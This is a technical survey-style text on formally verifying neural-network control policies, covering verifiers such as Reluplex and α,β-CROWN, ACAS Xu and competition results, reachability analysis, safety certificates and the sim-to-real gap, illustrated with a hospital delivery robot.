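Mixed-integer programming gives the choice of cases to a general-purpose optimiser. Let t be the neuron's input, which lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and let r be its output. A switch a, which is either 0 or 1, represents the case:

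r ≥ 0, r ≥ t, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ t − l(1 − a)

Setting the switch a to 1 forces r to equal t, and setting it to 0 forces r to equal 0. The optimiser searches for inputs and switch settings that together produce an unsafe output. If bound propagation has already shown that t can't change sign, the neuron needs no switch.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tries to avoid most of the case splits. Its solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, and temporarily allows ReLU conditions to be violated. In one small example, a network's output always equals its input, and the solver must find an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5. The solver starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. This violates the condition on one neuron, so the solver raises that neuron's input, which forces the network's input up to 0.5. Every condition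 then holds, and the solver hasn't split on any neuron.

Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others. In a test with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight simple queries, while the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Marabou, a later tool, extends this approach.

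Katz and colleagues proved that this verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but in the worst case, every known method for finding one or proving that none exists takes exponentially longer as the network grows. The problem is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle so that only inputs that solve the puzzle produce an unsafe output. Trained networks are often much easier to verify.

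### The collision-avoidance networks

The field's best-known test case is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues tested a prototype of 45 networks. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and receives five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network to use. Each network scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The table gives the results from 2017.

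| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | proved for all |
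| With an intruder close by and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | timed out |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated |
| Three more checks for consistent advice | 1 each | proved |

Checking the first property took about 110 hours for the 41 networks where the solver finished. The 35 violations of the second property turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice and so can rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. A counterexample can therefore result from a badly chosen requirement instead of a fault in the policy, and somebody has to judge which of the two caused it.

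Verifiers have since become much faster. The annual VNN-COMP contest for these tools included 186 problems based on the same ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools solved all of them, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. Part of the gain came from better hardware, since two of the three used graphics processors.

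However, deep RL did not produce these networks. The designers of ACAS X modeled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process in which the system observes only part of the state. They solved it by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter to calculate the best advice in each state, and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because certified aircraft computers have limited memory, engineers trained the networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Anyone who doubts a network's advice can check it against the table. The hospital has no such table for its robot, whose 16 lasers give it more than three times as many inputs as an ACAS Xu network.

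### Results on other control networks

α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 contest, combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound. It optimizes the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, and uses the constraints from each split to tighten them further. For small networks, it can also use mixed-integer programming. The table gives its results on ACAS Xu and the problems closest to control.

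| Task | Inputs | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small control tasks with safety certificates | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Stability of a simulated drone | 6 | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft by camera | 4 | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Predicting settings for a power grid | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 | 63 of 69 |

The first four tasks have at most six inputs. The camera task would normally have thousands, one for each pixel, but its designers put an image generator in front of the controller. The generator produces the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading error and two values for changes in the surroundings. The proof therefore covers only images that the generator can produce, which may exclude conditions such as a wet taxiway.

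The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The same tool solved all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, where some problems allowed only a single pixel to change, but only 62.5% of the problems on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, where every pixel could change slightly. The team that set the transformer problems had removed the easiest ones, so 62.5% understates how often the tool would succeed on ordinary images. Transformers are also harder because their attention mechanism, unlike a ReLU network, doesn't consist of straight-line pieces, as Marzari and colleagues point out in their survey.

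Verifiers can also report false proofs. In one set of 50 problems in the contest, every problem contained a deliberately hidden counterexample, so any reported proof had to be wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, while NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. The contest's scoring still awarded points for these false proofs. α,β-CROWN's developers had designed the problems, which may have favoured their tool, but the other tools' proofs were still wrong.

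Rounding is another source of error. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but chips round every number. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding prevents Reluplex from guaranteeing soundness. An assessor should run at least two independent verifiers and treat any disagreement as unresolved. It would be better if each tool produced a proof that a simple, separate program could check, which the VNN-COMP organisers name as a long-term goal. The contest's next round is scheduled for July 2026, so newer results may supersede these.

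### Finding every unsafe input

A single counterexample doesn't tell the hospital whether the robot moves forward only on one freak combination of readings or whenever a bed stands slightly to the left. Enumeration methods try to describe the whole set of inputs that lead to an unsafe output:

Γ = {x in X such that f(x) is in Y}

They usually describe Γ as a collection of boxes, each giving a range for every input. The supplier can then collect more training data from those ranges, or the hospital can keep the robot out of them.

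Enumerating all of a network's safe regions is harder than finding one counterexample. The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, which researchers generally believe is much harder than finding one. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) gives this difficulty as the reason for approximating the regions with a sampling method called ε-ProVe.

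RF-ProVe, a newer method from Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, works as follows:

1. It runs the network on about 20,000 random inputs and labels each output according to whether it is in Y.
2. It trains many small decision trees on these labels. Each tree cuts the input region into boxes.
3. It keeps the boxes that contain only inputs leading to Y.
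4. It checks that each box contains enough such inputs, or draws new ones from it, and discards the box if any new input doesn't lead to Y.

The number of inputs needed for each box comes from the same formula used for a test record with no failures. To show with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of a box leads to Y, the method needs ln(0.001)/ln(0.995), or about 1,380, inputs that all lead to Y. Skipping the fresh checks raised the share of wrongly included inputs to about 3.5% in two of three control tasks.

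The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe, PREMAP and an exact method. PREMAP uses sound bounds instead of sampling. Each table cell gives the coverage (the share of Γ that the boxes contain), the error (the share of the boxes that lies outside Γ) and the time in seconds.

| Task and target coverage | Exact | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS, 90% | 100%, 0%, 6,352 s | 90.8%, 0%, 12.8 s | 90.48%, 0.02%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.06%, 0.3 s |
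| Cart Pole, 75% | not run | 75.5%, 0%, 32.4 s | 76.47%, 0.27%, 2 s | 76.8%, 0.3%, 4.5 s |
| Lunar Lander, 75% | not run | 75.1%, 0%, 85.4 s | 76.51%, 0.5%, 12.2 s | 75.63%, 0.3%, 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin, 90% | not run | 78.7%, 0%, 656 s | 85.02%, 0.3%, 260 s | 90.08%, 0.3%, 66 s |

VCAS is a set of small networks for avoiding other aircraft by climbing or descending, and in Dubins rejoin one aircraft joins another in formation. The researchers set the target coverage in advance, so most of the coverage figures show only that a method reached its target. The exception is Dubins rejoin, where only RF-ProVe reached the target. It used 136 boxes, while PREMAP used 1,002 and ε-ProVe, which ran into memory problems, used 4,929. The exact method took almost two hours on VCAS and couldn't handle the larger control networks.

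These results come from RF-ProVe's own developers. The tasks were to find inputs where the policy prefers a particular action, whether or not that action was dangerous. The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately. Across 136 boxes, the chance that at least one is less than 99.5% pure could exceed 10%, although the measured errors stayed within the limit.

Whether the method lists safe or unsafe inputs matters for approval. If it lists unsafe inputs with 90% coverage, the hospital doesn't know where the other 10% of the unsafe region lies. An assessor could instead use PREMAP to list inputs where the robot reliably avoids going forward, and approve the robot only for those inputs. Because PREMAP's bounds are sound, incomplete coverage would then exclude some safe inputs but admit no unsafe ones. Coverage measures volume, however, and a small uncovered region can still account for many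 of the robot's deliveries.

### From one region to a whole policy

The proof for the bed covers readings within 3 centimetres of one scene, but the 30-centimetre rule applies to every scene with an obstacle that close ahead, whatever the other 15 lasers measure. If those lasers have a range of 10 metres, covering all the possible readings would take about 10³⁴ boxes 6 centimetres wide. The verifier therefore has to treat them all as one region, which makes the bounds looser. The region also includes readings that no real corridor could produce, such as distances that jump between 10 centimetres and 10 metres from one laser to the next. A counterexample made of such readings is no reason to reject the robot, but excluding these readings requires a precise description of what real corridors look like.

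A proof about readings doesn't guarantee that the readings are correct. For example, the false readings at the hospital's glass doors lie outside X, so the proof remains valid even when the robot drives into the glass. A proof that the robot won't go forward also doesn't show that a left turn is safe. Small errors in permitted actions can still build up over time.

Policies that sample their actions need a different property. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives every action some chance, so going forward can never be ruled out entirely. The assessor can instead require that the best alternative score at least 9.22 points more than forward. This keeps the chance of going forward below 1 in 10,000 per decision, because e^(−9.22) is just under 0.0001. A verifier for ReLU networks can check this margin as easily as which score is highest.

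The network in the delivery robot may already be small enough for these methods. With 16 lasers, two inputs for the destination and two layers of 64 neurons, it would have about 5,600 parameters, fewer than an ACAS Xu network. A policy that steers by camera may have millions of parameters and thousands of inputs. One built on a large language model may have billions of parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as the transformers on which the leading tool solved 62.5% of the problems.

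Even for a small policy, the verification problem gets larger when the assessor asks about several decisions in a row. In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) describe the direct approach, which joins k copies of the network to represent k steps, and warn that the time needed may grow exponentially. For a 500-step delivery, the robot's 128 neurons would become 64,000, more than 200 times as many as in an ACAS Xu network.

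## Proving properties over whole trajectories

Proofs about single decisions can't rule out that the delivery robot slowly drifts into a wall, and linking together one copy of the network for every step quickly becomes unmanageable. Reachability analysis instead computes the set of possible states one step at a time. The reachable set is all the states the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states. If it contains no collision states, no trajectory from those starting states ends in a collision.

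### Following a set of states through the loop

For the delivery robot, each step of the calculation has four parts:

1. **Starting set.** The assessor chooses a set of states, such as every position within 5 centimetres of the corridor's centre line and every heading within 2 degrees of straight ahead.
2. **Action set.** A model of the lasers gives the readings possible from those states. A single-decision verifier then bounds the network's output on those readings, which gives every action the policy might take.
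3. **Dynamics.** A model of the motors and floor gives the state that each action leads to.
4. **Next set.** The tool encloses all these new states in a simple shape, checks the shape for collisions and uses it as the starting set for the next step.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) combines the policy π and the dynamics f into one function, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), which maps each state to the next. Computing g(Xₜ) exactly for a set of states Xₜ is intractable when the policy is a neural network and the dynamics are nonlinear, so the tool computes a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. Repeating this step produces a tube of sets that contains every possible trajectory. The robot is proven safe if the tube stays clear of the walls. A tube that touches a wall is inconclusive, because the robot may be unable to reach the states where they overlap.

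If the policy might choose any of the robot's three actions from somewhere in the current set of states, the tool has to follow three new sets, one for each action. After ten such steps, it could have 59,049 sets to follow. Merging them into one shape keeps the number down but adds states that the robot can't reach.

The calculation can also run backwards from the collisions to find every state from which a collision is possible. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known version, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats disturbances as an opponent trying to cause a failure. The traditional method solves an equation on a grid of states. At 100 points per variable, the grid has 100 million points for four variables and 10²⁴ for 12. Researchers now train neural networks to approximate the solution, which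 takes much less computation, but an approximation alone isn't a proof.

### Why the bounds grow

Take a simpler robot that steers continuously. Its distance from the middle of the corridor is x metres, and at each step it moves sideways by u:

x′ = x + u, with u = −0.5x

Each step halves x's distance from the middle. If x starts anywhere between −1 and 1, after ten steps it lies within about ±0.001, or one millimetre.

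Suppose the tool records only the range of each quantity. Since x lies in [−1, 1], u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and adding the two ranges puts x′ in [−1.5, 1.5]. This range includes the case where the robot is one metre to the right and steers half a metre further right, which this policy never does. In a corridor three metres wide, the proof fails at the first step. The range grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step and reaches about ±58 metres after ten.

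Boxes also lose precision when the states rotate. A box drawn around a square rotated by 45 degrees is 1.41 times as wide as the square. If the tool redraws the box after each of ten such turns, the final box is 32 times as wide as the square, even though the square hasn't grown. Manganaris and colleagues call this the wrapping effect, and report that these errors compounded quickly in early tools that enclosed the network's outputs in boxes.

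### Better shapes and what they cost

The first remedy is to record how the action depends on the state. If the tool records that u lies within 0.01 of −0.5x, substituting this into the dynamics shows that x′ lies within 0.01 of 0.5x. After ten steps the range is ±0.021 metres, which is about 20 times the true range but narrow enough for any corridor.

A zonotope stores these links as a centre plus a list of directions in which the state can vary. Each step's error adds a new direction, so the list becomes long over 500 steps, and tools merge the smallest entries at some loss of precision. Taylor models use polynomials, which fit curved sets better, but a full polynomial in 12 variables grows from 455 terms at degree 3 to 6,188 at degree 5.

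Another remedy is to split the starting set. Even with plain intervals, cutting [−1, 1] into four equal pieces reduces the range after one step from ±1.5 to ±0.75, so the set shrinks instead of growing. But cutting the range of each of 12 variables into four produces nearly 17 million pieces.

### Requirements with deadlines

A reachable tube is enough to prove that the robot never touches a wall. Some of the hospital's requirements, such as the rule that the robot must be out of a wheelchair's path within five steps, depend on what happened earlier. The standard approach is to translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the trajectory and tracks outstanding obligations. For the wheelchair rule, the automaton needs one state for "nothing outstanding", five for the steps left before the deadline and one for a violation.

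The assessor then builds a product model, in which each state pairs a state of the building with a state of the automaton. The policy violates the requirement if it can reach a product state marked as a violation. This turns a requirement about time into a reachability check, but on a much larger model. With ten independent rules like the one for wheelchairs, the automaton would have to distinguish about 60 million combinations of deadlines. Marzari and colleagues note that the product can be exponentially larger than the original system, which makes exact checking intractable for long or high-dimensional problems.

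Most classical checkers also need a finite list of states. Manganaris and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Sun and colleagues that divided the space into regions and verified a simulated drone that navigated by laser, like the delivery robot. The method assumed linear dynamics and a ReLU network. Manganaris and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a discrete model can represent the environment faithfully.

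A 2023 method by Hashemi and colleagues, also described in the survey, avoids the automaton. It builds a network whose input is the starting state and whose output is the formula's margin over the whole trajectory. An ordinary network verifier can then look for a starting state with a negative margin. Existing tools can therefore check many temporal requirements, although the network still has to represent every step.

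### Certificates that replace the step-by-step calculation

Some proofs don't need to compute the tube. A barrier function B assigns a number to every state and has to satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x)) ≤ 0.

The robot starts in a state where B is zero or negative. By the third condition, every step from such a state leads to another one, so B never becomes positive. B is positive in every unsafe state, so the robot never enters one, however long it runs.

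For the robot that halves its distance, B(x) = x² − 1 works. B is at most 0 for starting positions within one metre of the middle, and it is 1.25 at the walls, where x is ±1.5. After one step, B is 0.25x² − 1, which is at most −0.75 whenever x² ≤ 1, so the robot stays within one metre of the middle. Checking a single step therefore proves safety for all time, in an example where plain intervals fail immediately.

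A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Here V(x) = x² falls by three-quarters at each step, so the robot approaches the middle of the corridor. A barrier alone would not show this, because a robot that stood still one metre from the middle would also satisfy it.

If visitors move at random, a collision may be possible but rare, and a barrier that rules it out completely can't exist. A supermartingale certificate bounds its probability instead. It is a score V that is never negative, with three further conditions:

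- V(x) ≤ 1 for every starting state
- V(x) ≥ β for every collision
- the expected value of V after the next step is at most V(x), until the delivery ends.

The average score can't rise above its starting value of 1. If more than one delivery in β led to a collision, those deliveries alone would bring the average above 1, because each contributes at least β and no delivery contributes less than 0. The chance of a collision is therefore at most 1/β. A certificate with β = 10,000 would prove that the system meets the hospital's whole limit without any test runs, if the model's probabilities were right. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a continuous-time version that guarantees a probability of at least 1 − 1/β that the system reaches its target while avoiding unsafe states.

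Finding a suitable function is the hard part. A common method trains a second neural network as the certificate and penalises it wherever a condition fails on sampled trajectories. As Manganaris and colleagues point out, such a network may still break the conditions between the samples. A verifier then has to check the conditions over the whole region and return any counterexample for further training, after which the process repeats. With a certificate, the verifier has to reason about only one step instead of 500, but it must show that the conditions hold for that step everywhere in the region. The certificate problems that the leading tool solved in the 2025 VNN-COMP contest had at most six inputs.

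### Proofs without a time limit

A tube can also give a proof for unlimited time if it stops producing new states. In 2021, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, presented what they describe as the first such method for neural networks controlling dynamical systems. It computes sets X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on until it reaches a step k where

Xₖ ⊆ X₀ ∪ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₖ₋₁

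Xₖ then contains only states that the calculation has already covered, so continuing can't reach any new ones. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe forever.

The shape of the sets determines whether this works. Bacci and colleagues trained policies to follow a car travelling at 28 metres per second without hitting it. Boxes bound each car's position separately, so they did not capture the gap between the cars and wrongly included a crash. Octagons can represent the gap, so they excluded the crash, but they also bounded the cars' positions along the road. Those positions grow forever, so no set was ever covered by earlier ones and the proof could not finish. The proof succeeded when the researchers designed a shape by hand that kept the gap and the speeds but left out position along the road.

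The policies came from deep RL, and most had two layers of 64 neurons, like the delivery robot's. With a limit of 300 seconds each, the method proved 11 of 11 policies safe for a bouncing-ball task and 20 of 22 for following the car. For Cart Pole, it proved three of six safe with a control step of 0.02 seconds and four of six with a step of 0.001 seconds. The Cart Pole proofs cover the angle of the pole but not how far the cart rolls.

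Allowing an error of up to 0.05 in the measured gap and speed reduced the number of car-following policies proved safe from 20 to five. Bacci and colleagues interpret this as a loss of safety, but the method can't show that, because its answer is inconclusive when the sets it computes touch an unsafe state or time runs out. Some of the other 17 policies may be safe even though the method couldn't prove it.

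### The scale that tools have reached

ARCH-COMP is an annual exercise in which developers run their reachability tools on the same problems and the same hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks. The table shows a selection, and the step counts are calculated from each task's duration and control rate.

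| Task | State variables | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 50 | four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Driving round an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 30 | two proved it, in 135 and 412 seconds |
| Driving round an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 30 | four proved it, in 2 to 33 seconds |
| Holding a drone at a set height | 12 | 50 | two proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
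| Docking a spacecraft | 4 | 40 | nobody proved it |
| Cart Pole | 4 | 500 | one proved it for a smaller starting set, in 227 seconds |

No network in the exercise has more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers. The report describes reinforcement learning only for the docking and obstacle tasks, and several of the other networks were trained to imitate an existing controller. The times also exclude the work of choosing settings for each problem, which the CORA team did for all of its benchmarks.

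The starting sets are often small. In the obstacle task, the robot starts at rest, facing an exactly known direction, in a square 0.2 units wide. CORA's proof for Cart Pole covers 40% of the original range in each of four variables, which is under 3% of the volume. JuliaReach could verify the drone only after shrinking the range of each of its six uncertain variables by a factor of 100.

A proof can have little margin for error, as in the docking problem, where a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches the target. At the nearest starting point the limit is about 0.403, and the highest starting speed is 0.396, so overestimating the speed there by 2% is enough to make the proof fail. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed rule, but CORA's reachable set also grew uncontrollably while simulated runs stayed stable. JuliaReach found a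 proof when it halved the range of starting velocities.

A closed-loop verdict also depends on what the model assumes people will do. In the VCAS aircraft-avoidance task, the pilot can choose how sharply to accelerate when following the networks' advice. With an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, two tools proved that the aircraft stays clear if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one permitted. The problem is harder with the hospital's visitors, because no policy is safe if they can move in any way. The assessor has to assume some limit on their movement, such as a maximum walking speed, and the proof holds only for visitors who stay within it.

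A verification result can depend on how often the controller updates. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its requirement when it updates every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, assumes continuous updates and found a violation. The proof applies only to the slower rate, so it does not show that faster control is safe.

The set of solved problems is essentially unchanged since 2025, although JuliaReach cut one proof from 40 minutes to 14. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) also describes scaling to many dimensions and long horizons as limited. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports experiments on systems with up to 72 dimensions and some tests on hardware. Its method builds reachability analysis into training and planning, so the results don't show that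 an assessor could verify an arbitrary frozen policy for a system of that size.

### Policies with memory, attention or cameras

For a recurrent policy, the state of the loop includes the network's hidden state. Suppose a robot works on a ward with only one nurse. One of its memory units is 1 if the nurse was last seen going behind the left-hand door, and another is 1 if the nurse was last seen going behind the right-hand door. Both units can never be 1 at the same time, but a tool that stores each unit's range separately still includes that combination, and may reject the robot for what it would do in that impossible state.

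Marzari and colleagues identify this as a central difficulty. The tool needs the set of hidden states that real histories can produce, and no general method separates these from impossible ones. Existing approaches either reduce the memory to a finite list of states or assume known dynamics, and the number of abstract states can grow exponentially with memory size or horizon length. Researchers are still developing richer shapes. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses hybrid zonotopes, which are sets that include on-off switches. The hospital can make the problem easier by resetting the robot's memory before each delivery, so that every proof starts from one known hidden state.

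Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, use a history of varying length, and their attention mechanism loosens the bounds on each step. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) offers closed-loop guarantees for a transformer that learned control by imitation. One is that the system never leaves a certain region, under stated assumptions about where it operates. The guarantee the paper presents as most important uses independent test runs to bound the probability that the policy's control cost is much higher than the best possible controller's, and was evaluated on 28 benchmark systems. This is closer to counting runs than to proving a property of every trajectory. It also limits control cost rather than unsafe behavior, so a policy could satisfy it and still be unsafe.

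If the robot uses a camera, the tool has to bound every image the robot could see from every position in the current set. The taxiing-aircraft proofs did this with an image generator that took only four numbers as input. In a closed loop, any error in the generator affects the next position, and therefore the next image. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) uses the geometry of how images change. This approach could describe how a door frame shifts as the robot moves, but reflections and a wet floor would need a separate model.

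### Whether robots can be verified one at a time

Two robots with 10,000 states each have 100 million joint states, and ten have 10⁴⁰. Marzari and colleagues suggest that when each robot acts on its own observations, an assessor can verify the robots separately and judge the team by its worst member, without making the analysis more conservative. They also ask when separate verification would be enough to guarantee the whole team's safety.

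Proving a property for each robot separately may not prevent failures when the robots interact. Suppose the assessor proves that each robot never enters an occupied doorway. Two robots approach from opposite sides, both observe that the doorway is empty, and both enter. They collide even though each obeyed its rule. If the assessor instead proves that each robot always waits when another is near, the two can wait for each other until both deliveries fail.

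Checking each robot separately can also reject a team that meets its requirements. If the hospital requires at least one robot to stay near the emergency cupboard, either robot may leave while the other stays, but a check on each robot alone would count the departure as a violation.

Verifying each robot separately works when the team's only requirement is that every robot obeys its own rule, such as "never exceed walking speed." Marzari and colleagues define the problem this way. Whether two robots collide depends on both their positions, so each robot's proof has to include assumptions about the other.

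An assume-guarantee contract states what each robot guarantees and what it assumes about the others. Robot A might guarantee that it enters a doorway only when it holds a permission signal, and assume that robot B does the same. Each robot's guarantee needs its own proof, and a third proof has to show that the signalling system never gives both robots permission at once. To avoid circular reasoning, the proofs work forward in time, showing that if both robots have kept their guarantees up to one step, each keeps its own at the next. Manganaris and colleagues report recent work on such contracts, but say that nobody has applied them to learned policies at the scale needed for practical use.

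### When the dynamics are uncertain

Every proof so far relies on a model of how the robot and its surroundings behave. A sceptic can argue that such proofs are worth little because the real robot may behave differently. For example, the robot that halves its distance is safe forever in a model that assumes it acts on its current position. If it acts on readings that are three steps old, the same steering rule makes it swing further to each side until it hits a wall. The proof is still correct for the model, but it doesn't apply to a robot with this delay.

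The reply is to prove the property for a set of models. Let the motors be up to 20% stronger or weaker than expected, and let an uneven floor push the robot by up to 0.1 metres at each step:

x′ = x + bu + w, with b between 0.8 and 1.2 and w between −0.1 and 0.1

Since u is −0.5x, each step leaves the robot at 40% to 60% of its previous distance from the middle, before the push is added. If it starts within one metre of the middle, it ends the step at most 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 metres away. The barrier x² − 1 still works, and would for pushes of up to 0.4 metres. One proof covers every combination of motor strength and floor within those limits, even if they change at every step.

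Researchers are extending the same idea to random environments. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) covers environments whose transition probabilities depend on unknown parameters. In the hospital example, one parameter might be how often a visitor steps out at the blind corner.

The second view is stronger, but a wider set of models makes a proof harder to find, as happened with the car-following policies when measurement errors were added. The set must also include the right kinds of error. No choice of b and w in the example represents a three-step delay, so the proof still doesn't cover it. The sceptic's objection stands until someone shows by measurement that the real robot and building fall within the set.

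### What would make these proofs useful for approval

The most promising change is to train policies that are easier to prove safe. In the ARCH-COMP obstacle task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a policy with standard training, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one with a network of the same size that was trained on sets of states instead of single points.

Other methods put the verifier's bounds into the training objective. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) does this for models of a drone and a unicycle. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) lengthens the horizon over which safety is proved in stages during training. Across five driving and drone tasks, it reports horizons up to ten times as long as those of earlier methods. Its method assumes that a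 known ReLU network describes the dynamics, and it may train several policies for different starting states. If it does, the assessor would have to freeze and check every policy and the rule that selects among them.

An assessor who already has a frozen policy can't use these methods without sending it back to the supplier. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) addresses this situation with ReachECO, which uses closed-loop reachability to work out what must change in the controller for it to pass verification. Most earlier repair methods rely on further training, which may never produce a policy that passes. A repaired policy is still a new version, so the assessor would have to repeat the other tests.

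The hospital also needs proofs for 500-step deliveries among moving people, but most proofs in the ARCH-COMP table cover 30 to 50 steps. One way to cover a longer route is to divide it into sections and prove each one separately. Ten 50-step proofs would cover a delivery if every state in which the robot can leave one section lies within the starting set for the next. Tools would have to find those sets automatically, whereas Bacci and colleagues had to design shapes by hand for two of their three tasks. Policies would have to bring the robot back to a narrow range of positions and headings before each section ends, so that errors don't carry into the next.

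## Whether test results carry over to the real world

If the delivery robot makes 30,000 deliveries in a simulator without failing, the assessor can bound its failure rate in that simulator. The bound applies to the hospital only if the simulator reproduces whatever makes the robot fail there. Proofs over trajectories have the same weakness, because they also start from a model. Researchers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the sim-to-real gap. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) traces part of it to simulated sensor readings that don't match real ones and to actions that the simulator oversimplifies.

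### How training exploits a simulator's errors

A simulator can be accurate on average and still mislead the assessor about a policy that trained in it, because training searches for high returns and some of the highest come from the simulator's errors. Suppose training compares 1,000 ways of driving through a ward, each with a true value of 70 points, and the simulator's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The option with the highest estimate will score about 86 on average, 16 points above its true value. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats this exploitation of simulator errors as inevitable when the simulator is learned from data. It proposes building the simulator as a game against a policy that looks for the largest discrepancy from reality.

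In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained a two-wheeled robot to jump a 1.2-metre gap and land on a staircase. When the robot took the ramp too slowly, its rear wheel hit the front edge of the stairs. This worked in the simulator, but on the real robot it burst tyres and broke rims and even carbon frames. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) suggests a similar problem with a robotic fish, whose policy commanded oscillations too fast for the real motor. The team never ran that policy on the fish, so this explanation is unproven.

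More tests in the same simulator would not reveal the problem. The slow jump would pass 10,000 simulated runs as easily as ten, and the extra runs would only narrow the confidence interval around the simulator's failure rate, which differs from the real one.

### Measuring the gap

Engineers usually start with parameter identification. They record how the real robot moves, then adjust the simulator's parameters θ, such as mass, friction and delay, to minimise the total error:

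error(θ) = Σₜ ‖real stateₜ − simulated stateₜ(θ)‖²

According to *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), engineers built one simulation model of the X-62A, a modified F-16, by fitting simple models to flight-test data at various flight conditions and stitching them together.

A simulator can match recorded data even when its parameters are wrong. A motor 20% weaker than expected and a robot 25% heavier than expected produce the same acceleration, so engineers can't distinguish them from a recording of acceleration alone. But at the same speed, the heavier robot would hit a patient with 25% more momentum. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) adds that parameters fitted for one simulator may not suit another, because simulators solve the physics differently.

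The assessor can also run the frozen policy in a simulator it never trained in. A failure there may show that the policy relies on a quirk of its training simulator. A pass is weaker evidence, because both simulators may leave out the same real-world features, such as glass doors. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends holding back some parameter settings, sensor conditions and delays for such tests.

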